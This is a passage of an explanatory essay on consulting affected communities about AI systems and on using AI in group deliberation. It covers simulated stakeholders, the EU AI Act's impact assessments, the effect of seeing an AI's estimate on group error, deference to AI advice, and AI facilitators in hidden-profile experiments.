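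The managers should ask patients about this as early as possible, ideally before settling on AI as the solution. Patients can then still point out that the real problem is something else, such as the phone line. If the managers wait until they are gathering information from vendors, they can at least put patients' worries to the vendors as questions. Data & Society also offers the method for use during a pilot, at launch or after a public row, but less can be changed at each later stage. Snohomish participants learned at their first session that the county already used several AI tools, including one that helps emergency call handlers decide what to ask. One participant asked "Why are we here" if the county was already using these tools.

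The clinic next reaches out through community organizations, which co-host the sessions. A tenants' association or disability group knows people who aren't on the clinic's mailing list, and its members have more reason to trust its invitation than the clinic's. Digital notices alone can shut people out. In a workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe, participants recalled older Black adults without internet access who missed information about COVID-19 vaccination. An organization's leaders may differ from its members, so the clinic should ask its partners to bring patients as well as staff.

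Each group then attends two sessions. The first is a 90-minute interactive introduction to AI, so that people who have never used a chatbot can follow the rest. The second opens with a presentation of at least ten minutes on the specific system, followed by an hour's discussion of what participants hope for, expect and fear. The agency runs both sessions separately for each group, which should help patients speak freely about the receptionists, and receptionists about the managers. The main risk is a biased introduction, because an agency that wants to buy a system will find it hard to give a neutral lecture on it. A partner organization could check the slides beforehand.

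Much of the preparation is practical. Data & Society's list includes a wheelchair-accessible room, trained interpreters, gift cards for participants, a separate fee for the partner organizations, snacks and childcare. These things largely determine who can come. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues insist that researchers should never expect free labour from community members, but they add that someone who badly needs the money may not feel free to refuse, particularly when the payment is for personal data. Paying people for their time whether or not they answer every question can reduce this pressure.

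Finally, staff analyse what they heard and write a report. Data & Society recommends publishing it, sharing it with the communities that took part, and giving the public someone to contact afterwards. The report will be more useful if it lists each concern beside the change the agency made in response, or its reason for making none. The agency could also announce before the sessions which findings would make it drop the purchase. This would still be consultation, but the agency would find the results harder to ignore.

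Each participant spends about two hours and forty minutes, compared with the roughly 40 hours Mehr Demokratie reports for Snohomish, so an agency can hear from several groups with the effort one assembly takes. But an hour of discussion is only long enough to raise problems, not to work out a policy. Data & Society also states that the method does not measure a system's effects, so the clinic would still need to test whether its AI ranks some patients' requests unfairly.

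The clinic committee could have used the same procedure to choose its site, with a briefing on the two buildings in place of the lecture on AI.

### Whether affected people find harms that others miss

Much of the case for involving affected people rests on the factual claim that people who live with a system notice harms that experts overlook. If experts could find the same harms alone, consultation would still matter for legitimacy, but a safety team in a hurry might skip it. Some workshops have assessed risks without affected people.

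The claim that involving affected people improves decisions is plausible because they know things that nobody else in the process knows, such as which bus makes its last run at six. Hidden profiles are similarly hard because the relevant facts are spread unevenly across the group. There is less direct evidence for the claim than people's confidence in it suggests.

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of O'ahu. Hawaii's schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and their teachers are quickly adopting generative AI. The educators discussed cases in which AI had misrepresented the culture, then designed tools to catch such errors. They wanted to see an answer's sources, know whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian account, and be able to flag problems.

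Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook. The answer described an initial welcome, growing tensions and a tragic death, but left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases from his crew that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A historian with no ties to Hawaii could have spotted these omissions, since both facts are in published histories. The educators' view of sources is better evidence that affected people can notice problems outsiders would miss. Ordinary source-checking tools link an answer to a document, but these teachers wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge, because its lineage is central in Hawaiian culture. An outside auditor would be unlikely to test for that, because it involves a different idea of what makes a source good.

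Zhao and colleagues caution that the harms and designs in their study may not apply elsewhere. Also, the participants were teachers, who use the tools, and their pupils may have other complaints.

In the second study, *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) looked for harms to queer people by running a 90-minute workshop with 16 queer attendees at EurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The attendees worked in four groups, each with one scenario: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that targets advertisements using what people confide in it, a system that removes sexually explicit images, or the work of labelling hateful posts to train such systems. For 30 minutes, they used worksheets to sort harms into four types and link them to stages of development.

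The groups traced many harms to decisions made before anyone trained a model. On image removal, for example, they asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. Testing the finished system's accuracy would mean accepting that definition. The therapy group also said the chatbot may be worth its risks for a young person with no safe access to an affirming therapist.

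Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that all the participants had technical backgrounds in AI, and that the shared worksheets may have nudged the groups towards similar findings. There was also no comparison with an audit by people outside the community, so the study cannot show that outsiders would have missed anything. The harms the participants found are consistent with patterns already documented in the literature, so they are probably real, but a careful reader of that literature might have found them too.

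A good test would ask affected people, experts without that experience, and an LLM to list the possible harms of the same real system, with equal time. Judges who did not know who wrote each list would decide which harms were new and credible, and later complaints would show which ones occurred. Until someone runs this test, the claim deserves moderate confidence. It is strongest for knowledge that nobody has written down and for disputes over what should count as harm.

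### Simulated stakeholders

Some developers now use LLMs to play the affected people. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to needs UN stakeholders had expressed to the United Nations University. The user enters a policy scenario, and an LLM works out which demographic traits matter and creates personas, each with its own background and values. The personas propose policies and object to one another's proposals. Every objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats unanswered objections as conceded. The user then gets reports that evaluate the proposals under several value systems, including the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

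The best argument for such a tool is that it can warn a group early about people it has forgotten. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that if the initial list leaves out a group, no later stage can recover it, and the same is true of a real consultation. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) expands the list by starting with five standard roles, such as developers, end users and regulators, and having an LLM repeatedly recommend further stakeholders, much as an interviewer asks each person whom to speak to next. A full run of KITA AI takes several minutes, so the clinic committee could quickly discover that it forgot about night cleaners.

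KITA AI also reports disagreement instead of forcing the personas into a consensus, which makes it harder for a committee to claim that "stakeholders" supported its plan. But a language model generates both sides of each disagreement. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that the debates carry the models' biases, that experts must interpret the debates, and that nobody should treat them as a consultation with the population.

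Angelina Wang, who also worked on the Hawaii study, raised a more fundamental objection in 2025 with Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson. They argued that LLMs tend to misrepresent the groups they imitate and understate the differences within them. Training text seldom identifies its writers, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people write about blindness. Training also favours likely answers, which removes much of the variety within a group. A committee that consulted ten simulated bus passengers could get the same opinion from all of them.

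Better models may reduce these errors, but personas would still have no firsthand experience to report. A real patient can say that the ramp at site B ices over in January, whereas a persona can only guess that ramps are sometimes icy. A real patient can also refuse to answer, object to the question, complain to a newspaper or take the clinic to court. An organization that replaces patients with personas avoids all of this, which is one reason to distrust its motives.

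It is also unclear how to validate a simulation. KITA AI has a mode that replays past policy debates, using only web pages from before each debate ended, and tries to reproduce the outcome. Success would show that the system can predict what policymakers did, but an accurate replay would also reproduce any failure to consider the affected people.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different uses in mind. Using simulation to add people to an invitation list carries little risk, since the real people can correct the model's mistakes. Using it to remove people from the list, or to report what a group "thinks", is open to every objection above. A committee can limit itself to the first use by recording whom it invited because of the simulation and never quoting a persona as evidence.

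### Who stays away when AI facilitates

Using AI to run the meeting can also change who comes to it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarizing contributions or translating. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part. When the task was attributed to humans, 47.4% of answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0% when it was attributed to AI. The share expecting a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

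Among people who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. People were especially wary of AI that summarizes or organizes arguments, the tasks where many researchers expect it to help most. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same.

Sending more invitations could replace the volunteers lost to a seven-point drop, but it wouldn't correct the group's makeup, because the people who drop out differ from those who stay. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found little or no drop among people who saw benefits in AI and few risks, and a larger one among people who worried about it. If both halves of the public were equally willing to begin with and the whole decline came from the more worried half, willingness in that half would fall from 47.4% to 32.6%. The worried half would then supply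 41% of the volunteers instead of 50%, however many invitations organizers sent.

The tilt matters most when the subject is AI. Rhodes joined the Snohomish assembly because she was "very against AI", and later helped write the environmental appendix. An AI facilitator might have kept her away, and the assembly's members would then have seemed more relaxed about AI than the county's residents were. The problem is worse for a group of affected people, because those already harmed by an automated system have good reason to avoid another one. AI may help quieter or lower-status members, but only those who attend.

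The survey asked about a hypothetical session, and none of the respondents tried an AI facilitator, so real turnout could fall by more or less than these figures. Attitudes may also have changed since the survey in February 2025, and Germans may differ from people elsewhere. But like these respondents, most people have no experience of AI in a deliberation when they receive an invitation.

When selecting participants, organizers can balance the sample for attitudes toward AI along with other traits. In the invitation, they can say exactly what the AI will do and which human is in charge, and offer a way to take part without AI. Hiding the AI would raise turnout only until people found out. If a decision needs the trust of people who dislike AI, the simplest option is to use a human facilitator and limit AI to tasks that participants can switch off, such as captioning.

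### What the law requires

European Union law will soon require some organizations to consider the people their AI systems affect, but not to consult them. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, they must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk AI system. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often. They must also identify the categories of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

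The preamble to the Act suggests involving representatives of the affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. An agency could complete the assessment without contacting anyone in those groups, which would fall short of even the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder. A simulated panel of stakeholders would make the assessment even easier to complete this way.

The duty in Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and delayed it, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 27 is in the third. Article 27 concerns the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, for which the new starting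 date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires an organization that plans high-risk processing of personal data to assess the impact first and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. A European clinic that wanted an AI to rank its patients' appointment requests would probably have to consider asking the patients for their views.

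## Forming individual judgements before the AI gives its view

Once the clinic committee knows who will take part, it has to decide when to see the AI's recommendation. It could open the meeting with the recommendation, or wait until every member has written down their own view. Even if the recommendation is the same, the order affects how much the members' own judgements add to it.

### Why a shared starting point makes errors alike

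Suppose the committee asks five local health workers how many patients a day site A would attract, and averages their estimates. If they judge separately, their errors partly cancel, as in Galton's ox-weighing competition. Now suppose all five first see an AI's estimate of 80 when the true figure is 60. Each will probably give a higher estimate than they would have alone. They may still give five different numbers, but most will be too high. As Douven stresses in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a crowd benefits from weakly correlated errors, which are not the same as spread-out estimates.

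A formula shows how much this costs. Let *s* be the typical size of one person's error (its standard deviation), *n* the number of people, and *r* the correlation between any two people's errors. The standard error of the average, meaning how far it typically falls from the truth, is

√( s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n )

The formula comes from adding up the errors. Each of the *n* people contributes s² to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes another rs². Dividing by n² turns the variance of the total into the variance of the average. For five people with s = 10:

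| Correlation between errors (r) | Standard error of the average | Number of independent people with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Adding people doesn't solve the problem, because the standard error never falls below s√r, however large *n* gets. When r = 0.6, that limit is 7.7, so a thousand health workers with errors this closely correlated would give a worse average than two who estimated independently, whose standard error would be 7.1. The formula also assumes that errors centre on the truth. If the AI pulls everyone's estimate upwards by the same amount, the average will also be biased upwards by that amount.

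Consulting several AIs may not restore much independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1, because any two forecasters who both say 50% then have the same error. The models are also old. But a study of people with AI advisers, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), had consistent results. When predicting incomes, people with three AI advisers were right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for people with one, and five advisers brought no clear improvement over one.

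Using AI does not always lead people to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, some participants had AI help for 15 cases and then judged 15 more without it. On those later cases, they shared fewer errors than people who had never had help, and the combined judgements of three of them were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 87.4% for three people who had never had help. They seem to have learned from the AI while still making independent judgements. Spiro also found no clear sign that LLM errors had spread to the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site. However, the analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

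### When the AI's answer is worth having

An accurate AI can reduce individual errors enough to offset the correlation it causes. If seeing its estimate cut each health worker's typical error from 10 to 5, the average would have a standard error of 4.1 even with r = 0.6, slightly lower than for five independent people without help. To break even, the AI would have to nearly halve everyone's typical error, to about 5.4.

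An AI that is no more accurate than the members can still help if its errors differ from theirs. Adding its estimate as a sixth independent one would lower the standard error from 4.5 to 4.1. But an AI with a typical error of 20, given the same weight as each person, would raise the standard error to 5.0. A group therefore needs to know how accurate the AI has been on similar cases before deciding how much weight to give it.

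These benefits are easier to get when people and the AI judge separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way of doing this for yes-or-no decisions in *Beyond AI advice*. One person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. When only one of them is right, the second person chooses the correct answer 70% of the time, which adds 9.8% of cases where the first person was right and 16.8% where the AI was. The total is about 83%, better than either alone.

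Berger and colleagues compared this method with showing people the AI's advice, using more than 41,000 judgements from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The method did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, those who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker chose that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The gains were still larger than the losses because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

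The method needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the task. It also needs people with some skill at the task. In detecting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, it did worse than several versions of AI advice with explanations or a statement of the AI's accuracy. The researchers recombined existing answers, so no real team used the method in this study, and none of the tasks involved discussion.

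### Whether groups defer to AI

In an early test, groups were more likely than individuals to follow bad AI advice, even though one sceptic is enough to start an argument about it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 93 people working alone and 92 groups of two or three to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that some US states have used. Each group had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

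Groups gave the same answer as COMPAS 73% of the time and individuals 60%, although the program was right on only 57% of the defendants in the pool. When COMPAS was wrong, groups still agreed with it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. Groups also followed it more often when it was right, so the two effects largely cancelled out and accuracy did not differ significantly (57.8% for groups and 55.3% for individuals). Judging by the chat logs, the deference seems to have arisen in two ways. A message giving the program's prediction appeared at the top of every chat, and some discussions opened with a member agreeing with it. In others, members decided to "just go with the machine" when they could not settle a disagreement.

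The groups did have some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the program, and their accuracy differed by 1.8 percentage points between Black and white defendants, compared with 14 points for individuals. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that working in teams may have helped staff benefit from an algorithm, but it did not compare teams with individuals deciding alone.

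LLMs give reasons as well as predictions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where a team could confer, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and talked again before giving a final answer.

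The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the AIs' answers to 81.7% afterwards. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a correct one in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them. They deferred far less than people did in the COMPAS experiment, perhaps partly because they answered before seeing the AIs' answers. But no team saw the AIs' answers first, so the study cannot isolate the effect of order. Quiz answers are also easier to check than a prediction about a stranger's future, because an expert who sees the right name often recognizes it.

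Answering first also led teams to treat an AI's agreement as confirmation. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. Confidence scores were barely better than chance at showing which answer to trust in a disagreement. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful. These models are newer than COMPAS but well behind the best ones now. Agreement from a more accurate AI would be a better sign that an answer is right, but it still wouldn't be safe to rely on.

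Many committee decisions involve values, where nobody can check the answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, usually one that most people would find objectionable. Two other groups heard the same answers from an "AI", which was a set of robotic recordings played by a hidden assistant. For one of these groups, the AI added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. Everyone in these three groups answered both aloud and on a private form. A control group answered without hearing anyone.

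The AI that gave reasons had an effect statistically indistinguishable from that of the human majority, while the AI that gave only answers had a much smaller effect. That comparison is hard to rely on because Venerina and colleagues describe their conformity score inconsistently. They take the baseline from people under no pressure, yet count closeness to it as conformity. The difference between spoken and written answers does not depend on the score. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote privately, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons.

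Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the actors in public but changed their minds in response to the AI. This is plausible, though the researchers did not record each person's view beforehand or check whether any change lasted. If they are right, a secret ballot protects committee members from pressure by colleagues but does little against a persuasive AI they have already heard. The committee would have to collect private judgements before members see the AI's reasons.

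### A chatbot that asks questions before the meeting

One weakness of writing down a view alone is that people easily list reasons for what they already believe. An AI can help by privately asking each person questions, without recommending anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three.

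Each participant read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. People in 128 groups talked to a chatbot. Those in 132 groups wrote answers to three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone with a different view might reason. Those in the remaining 131 groups watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present.

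The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and covered the same three questions in conversation. The researchers told it to:

- keep each reply to two or three sentences, and ask a question only if the answer would deepen the person's thinking;
- ask for the main reason behind a view once, without pressing for further reasons on the same side;
- ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step, when this could expose an assumption;
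- invite the person to imagine an opposing argument, or offer one, but never a string of objections;
- avoid praising or criticizing the person's position, or trying to make it less extreme;
- suggest a web search if the person asked for a fact, and spend the last two minutes summing up the person's view.

To measure the discussions, the researchers used a version of the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme from 2003 for rating political debate. It gives every relevant message a score on seven scales:

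| Scale | Range | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0–1 | Responding to what others have said |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | Giving at least two complete arguments that link a reason to a conclusion |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | Appealing to the common good or the needs of the worst off |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | Speaking positively of people the policy affects |
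| Respect for demands | 0–2 | Speaking positively of another person's proposal |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | Acknowledging an opposing argument and valuing it |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | Seeking common ground or a compromise on the policy itself |

A group's score is the average total score of its relevant messages. In the clinic committee, "I prefer site B" would score 0 for justification, while "site B is near the bus station, so patients without cars can reach it" would score 2. The index does not measure whether a group is right. A message that only says the owner of site A will sign a long lease gets a low score, though that fact might decide which site the committee should choose.

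Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored higher than groups that had reflected in writing (d = 0.27), which did no better than the video groups. The gain over the video groups was 0.23 points on a scale that runs to about 15, a modest improvement from seven minutes' work.

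The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposing sides (d = 0.38 compared with the video). The other 88 groups showed no detectable benefit, but they were too few to rule out a moderate one. The index may also favour divided groups, since a message scores zero for respecting counterarguments when nobody has made one.

The advantage over writing is less certain than the advantage over the video. It fell just short of statistical significance when Li and colleagues weighted each group's members equally instead of each message. The Gemma model that held the conversations also scored the messages, so its scores might have been biased towards arguments those conversations had shaped. In a check on 108 messages, its total scores correlated fairly well with those of human raters (0.70), but its scores for respect for groups barely matched theirs. The study also did not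 include a human partner asking the same questions, so a thoughtful colleague might do just as well.

The surveys suggest why the conversation helped. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a better grasp of their reasons, than people who had written alone. Writing alone made people less confident that they understood the policy, but their positions were slightly more extreme than those of people who had watched the video. Explaining a policy to oneself can reveal gaps in knowledge without providing the other side's arguments.

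The chatbot also led people to reconsider earlier. Before any discussion, 30% of its users had changed their rating, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far and in similar directions, which is evidence that the chatbot did not generally steer opinion on these three policies. Opinions within a group also converged most after the chatbot. Li and colleagues read this as a sign of deeper consensus, but it could also mean that members had met similar counterarguments from the same model. A committee that uses such a chatbot should record each person's position before the conversation begins, as the experiment did. It should also give the chatbot the experiment's instructions, because an ordinary chatbot will usually just answer the question.

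### Provoking people's reasoning without judging it

De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, argue for a more combative kind of preparation. They draw on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. People are biased when they look for reasons on their own side but better at finding flaws in other people's reasons. This bias can be useful in a group that disagrees but wants the truth, because each member builds the best case for one option and the others attack it.

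De Jong and colleagues propose three steps before the meeting. People first develop their ideas without AI, so that they feel the ideas are theirs and do not all start from the same suggestions. An LLM then helps them put their case clearly and find support for it. Finally, the LLM raises likely objections so that they can prepare responses. It should not judge who is right, because people may accept its judgement instead of examining one another's arguments.

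This proposal fits the findings on deference, but De Jong and colleagues did not test it in an experiment. In its middle step, the LLM would lightly affirm a person's reasoning to strengthen their commitment to defending it, whereas the chatbot that Li and colleagues designed and tested was instructed to affirm nothing. The better choice depends on the group. If members hold opposing views, well-prepared advocates can expose weak points on every side. But all three members of the clinic committee initially prefer site B, so helping each of them argue more persuasively for it would obscure the facts about site A that they need to share. Neutral questions about what each person knows would serve that committee better.

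### A sequence a group can use

No experiment has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step addresses a problem described above. Teams that have used AI in impact assessments have also wanted to write down their own ideas first.

1. Each member works alone, without seeing the AI's answer. They list what they know about both sites, then write down which they prefer, why, and how sure they are. Anyone who wants to can then talk to a questioning chatbot, but leaves the original note unchanged.
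2. The members reveal their notes at the same time, going through the facts before the preferences. Nobody can then copy the chair, and the repairs, the lack of a nearby clinic and the long lease all come up before anyone defends site B.
3. The AI's answer appears, with the evidence for it and the AI's record on similar decisions. The AI should work from the question and the source documents, not from the members' notes. If it has read the notes, its agreement may only be an echo.
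4. The members discuss where they disagree with one another or with the AI, and what evidence would settle each point. They also test any answer that everyone shares, since the quiz teams found it hardest to drop a mistake that an AI had confirmed. If they reach a deadlock, they ask someone who has not seen the AI's answer to judge the case, instead of letting the AI break the tie.
5. Each member privately records a second judgement and the reason for any change, before the group votes. Privacy matters here because people may say one thing in front of colleagues and believe another. The two sets of notes also help the group check later who or what shaped the decision.

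Writing down an answer first can make people reluctant to change it. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets usually kept their own answers when a correct AI disagreed, so the chair should explain that the first note is a record, not a position to defend. The sequence also takes time, so a group choosing a date for its next meeting can skip it. If the clinic committee has only half an hour, it can leave out the chatbot and shorten the discussion, but it should keep the five minutes of silent writing at the start. Members can ask for the AI's answer at any point, but once they have read it, they can no longer form a judgement without its influence.

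## Using AI to facilitate the discussion

The three members of the clinic committee put their notes side by side before the discussion, so they can all read about the repairs, the lease and the lack of a nearby clinic. They may still overlook these facts if one member does most of the talking, or if the group keeps returning to the bus station and the low rent, which everyone knew about from the start. Two large experiments tested whether an AI facilitator can prevent these problems and improve the decision, and their results differed.

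### How an AI facilitator works

An AI facilitator has to read what people have said, decide whether to speak, choose what to do and whom to address, and then write the message. Córdova and colleagues built a system for three-person text chats that handles each step separately. It uses GPT-5 as a scorer and as a writer.

1. The software checks the chat every ten seconds. If someone has written, it sends the transcript to the scorer.
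2. The scorer rates three possible messages from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message. Its instructions put moderate need at 60–70 and strong need at 80–100.
3. The software takes the message with the highest score. If that score is 70 or lower, it posts nothing.
4. If the score is above 70, the writer drafts the message in fewer than 75 words.
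5. The software checks the chat again. If someone has written in the meantime, it discards the draft and returns to the scorer with the new transcript.
6. Otherwise it delivers the message. In one version everybody sees it. In the other, each member has a private AI whose messages only that member can read.

The scorer's instructions list cues for each message:

| Message | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
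|---|---|---|
| Summary | Members discuss several topics at once, repeat themselves or ask what they have covered | The discussion has just begun, keeps to one clear issue or has had a recent summary |
| Nudge | One or two people dominate, or someone has been silent for 8–10 messages or has given only general impressions | Everyone has recently said something of substance, or the AI has just nudged someone |
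| Devil's advocate | All three agree quickly, without objections or alternatives | Members already disagree, or nobody has made a proposal yet |

Suppose two members of the clinic committee are comparing rents, while the third, who found out about the lease, has written only "B looks good to me". The scorer might give a summary 40, a devil's advocate message 65 and a nudge 85. The software would then send the nudge, asking the third member what they know about the terms each owner is offering. If all three then agreed on site B, the devil's advocate score would rise, and the writer would argue for site A using only what the members had said, so it could not mention the lease unless one of them already had.

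The scores are a model's guesses, and the threshold of 70 is also a judgement. Córdova and colleagues chose it after reading pilot conversations, to avoid interrupting useful exchanges or ignoring silent members.

Other systems give AI a smaller role. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform hosts video discussions, usually among 8–15 people, and had served more than 30,000 participants by the end of 2025. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that it has no AI host because they want participants to talk to each other and run the discussion themselves. Following fixed rules, the platform gives each speaker 45 seconds, shows everyone the queue and lets the group vote to move on. AI transcribes the discussion, tracks which of the organizers' prepared arguments have been discussed least, and flags possible abuse to a human supervisor.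 The software offers no summaries or opinions of its own.

### More facts shared, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host an international sporting event. Ten facts described each city, and each good fact counted as +1, each bad one as −1 and each neutral one as 0. Eldoron was the best choice with 6 points, ahead of Myloria with 2 and Cragnio with 0. But each member saw only 14 or 15 of the 30 facts, and on every member's sheet Myloria came first with 3 points, while Eldoron had 1 or 2.

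The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a single written message asking members to share everything relevant, a sixth participant acting as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member called on it. The human and AI facilitators knew none of the facts and had the same main instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

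| | No help | Written message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra facts shared, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the AI clearly increased the number of facts shared. Groups with the AI sent about as many messages as the others, but their messages contained more facts. The gain seems to have come mainly from people who would otherwise have added nothing, since the least active member of each group contributed more and the most active member did not.

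The decisions did not improve, as the differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. The last two rows suggest why the extra facts did not help. In 63% of the AI-assisted groups, the facts that members had shared favoured Eldoron, yet only 23% chose it. Most of these groups had enough information but did not use it. Facts about Myloria were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron, as one would expect if members interpreted new facts in light of their first preference.

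Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring assumes every fact matters equally. A group that cared more about nightlife than public transport could reasonably have chosen Myloria. But groups in earlier hidden-profile studies did much better when every member had all the facts from the start, which suggests that a fact helps a group less when members learn it after forming a preference.

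### Better decisions in a hiring task

Córdova and colleagues gave 138 groups of three a different hidden profile, in which they chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The researchers told participants that the right candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the other two had three each. Everyone saw the ratings on four attributes, and each member privately saw the ratings on two more. One member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C.

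The groups discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes, and each member then voted. A group succeeded only if all three members chose A, in which case each earned a $1.50 bonus.

| | No AI | Private AI for each member | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that unanimously chose A | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Private facts about A that members shared, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
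| Repetition of facts everyone knew, relative to no AI | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate, relative to no AI | 1 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

The success rate rose from 33% to 57% with either kind of AI. The AI multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.3. The increase in private facts shared about A was clear only with the shared AI, and the drop in members repeating themselves was clear only with the private one.

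The private AI produced just as many correct decisions without clearly increasing the sharing of private facts, so something else must have helped. Córdova and colleagues counted how many members of each group had seen enough by the end of the discussion to put A ahead. Among groups where at most one member had, those with AI chose A more often: 15 of 33 with private AIs and 10 of 23 with a shared one, compared with 6 of 28 without AI.

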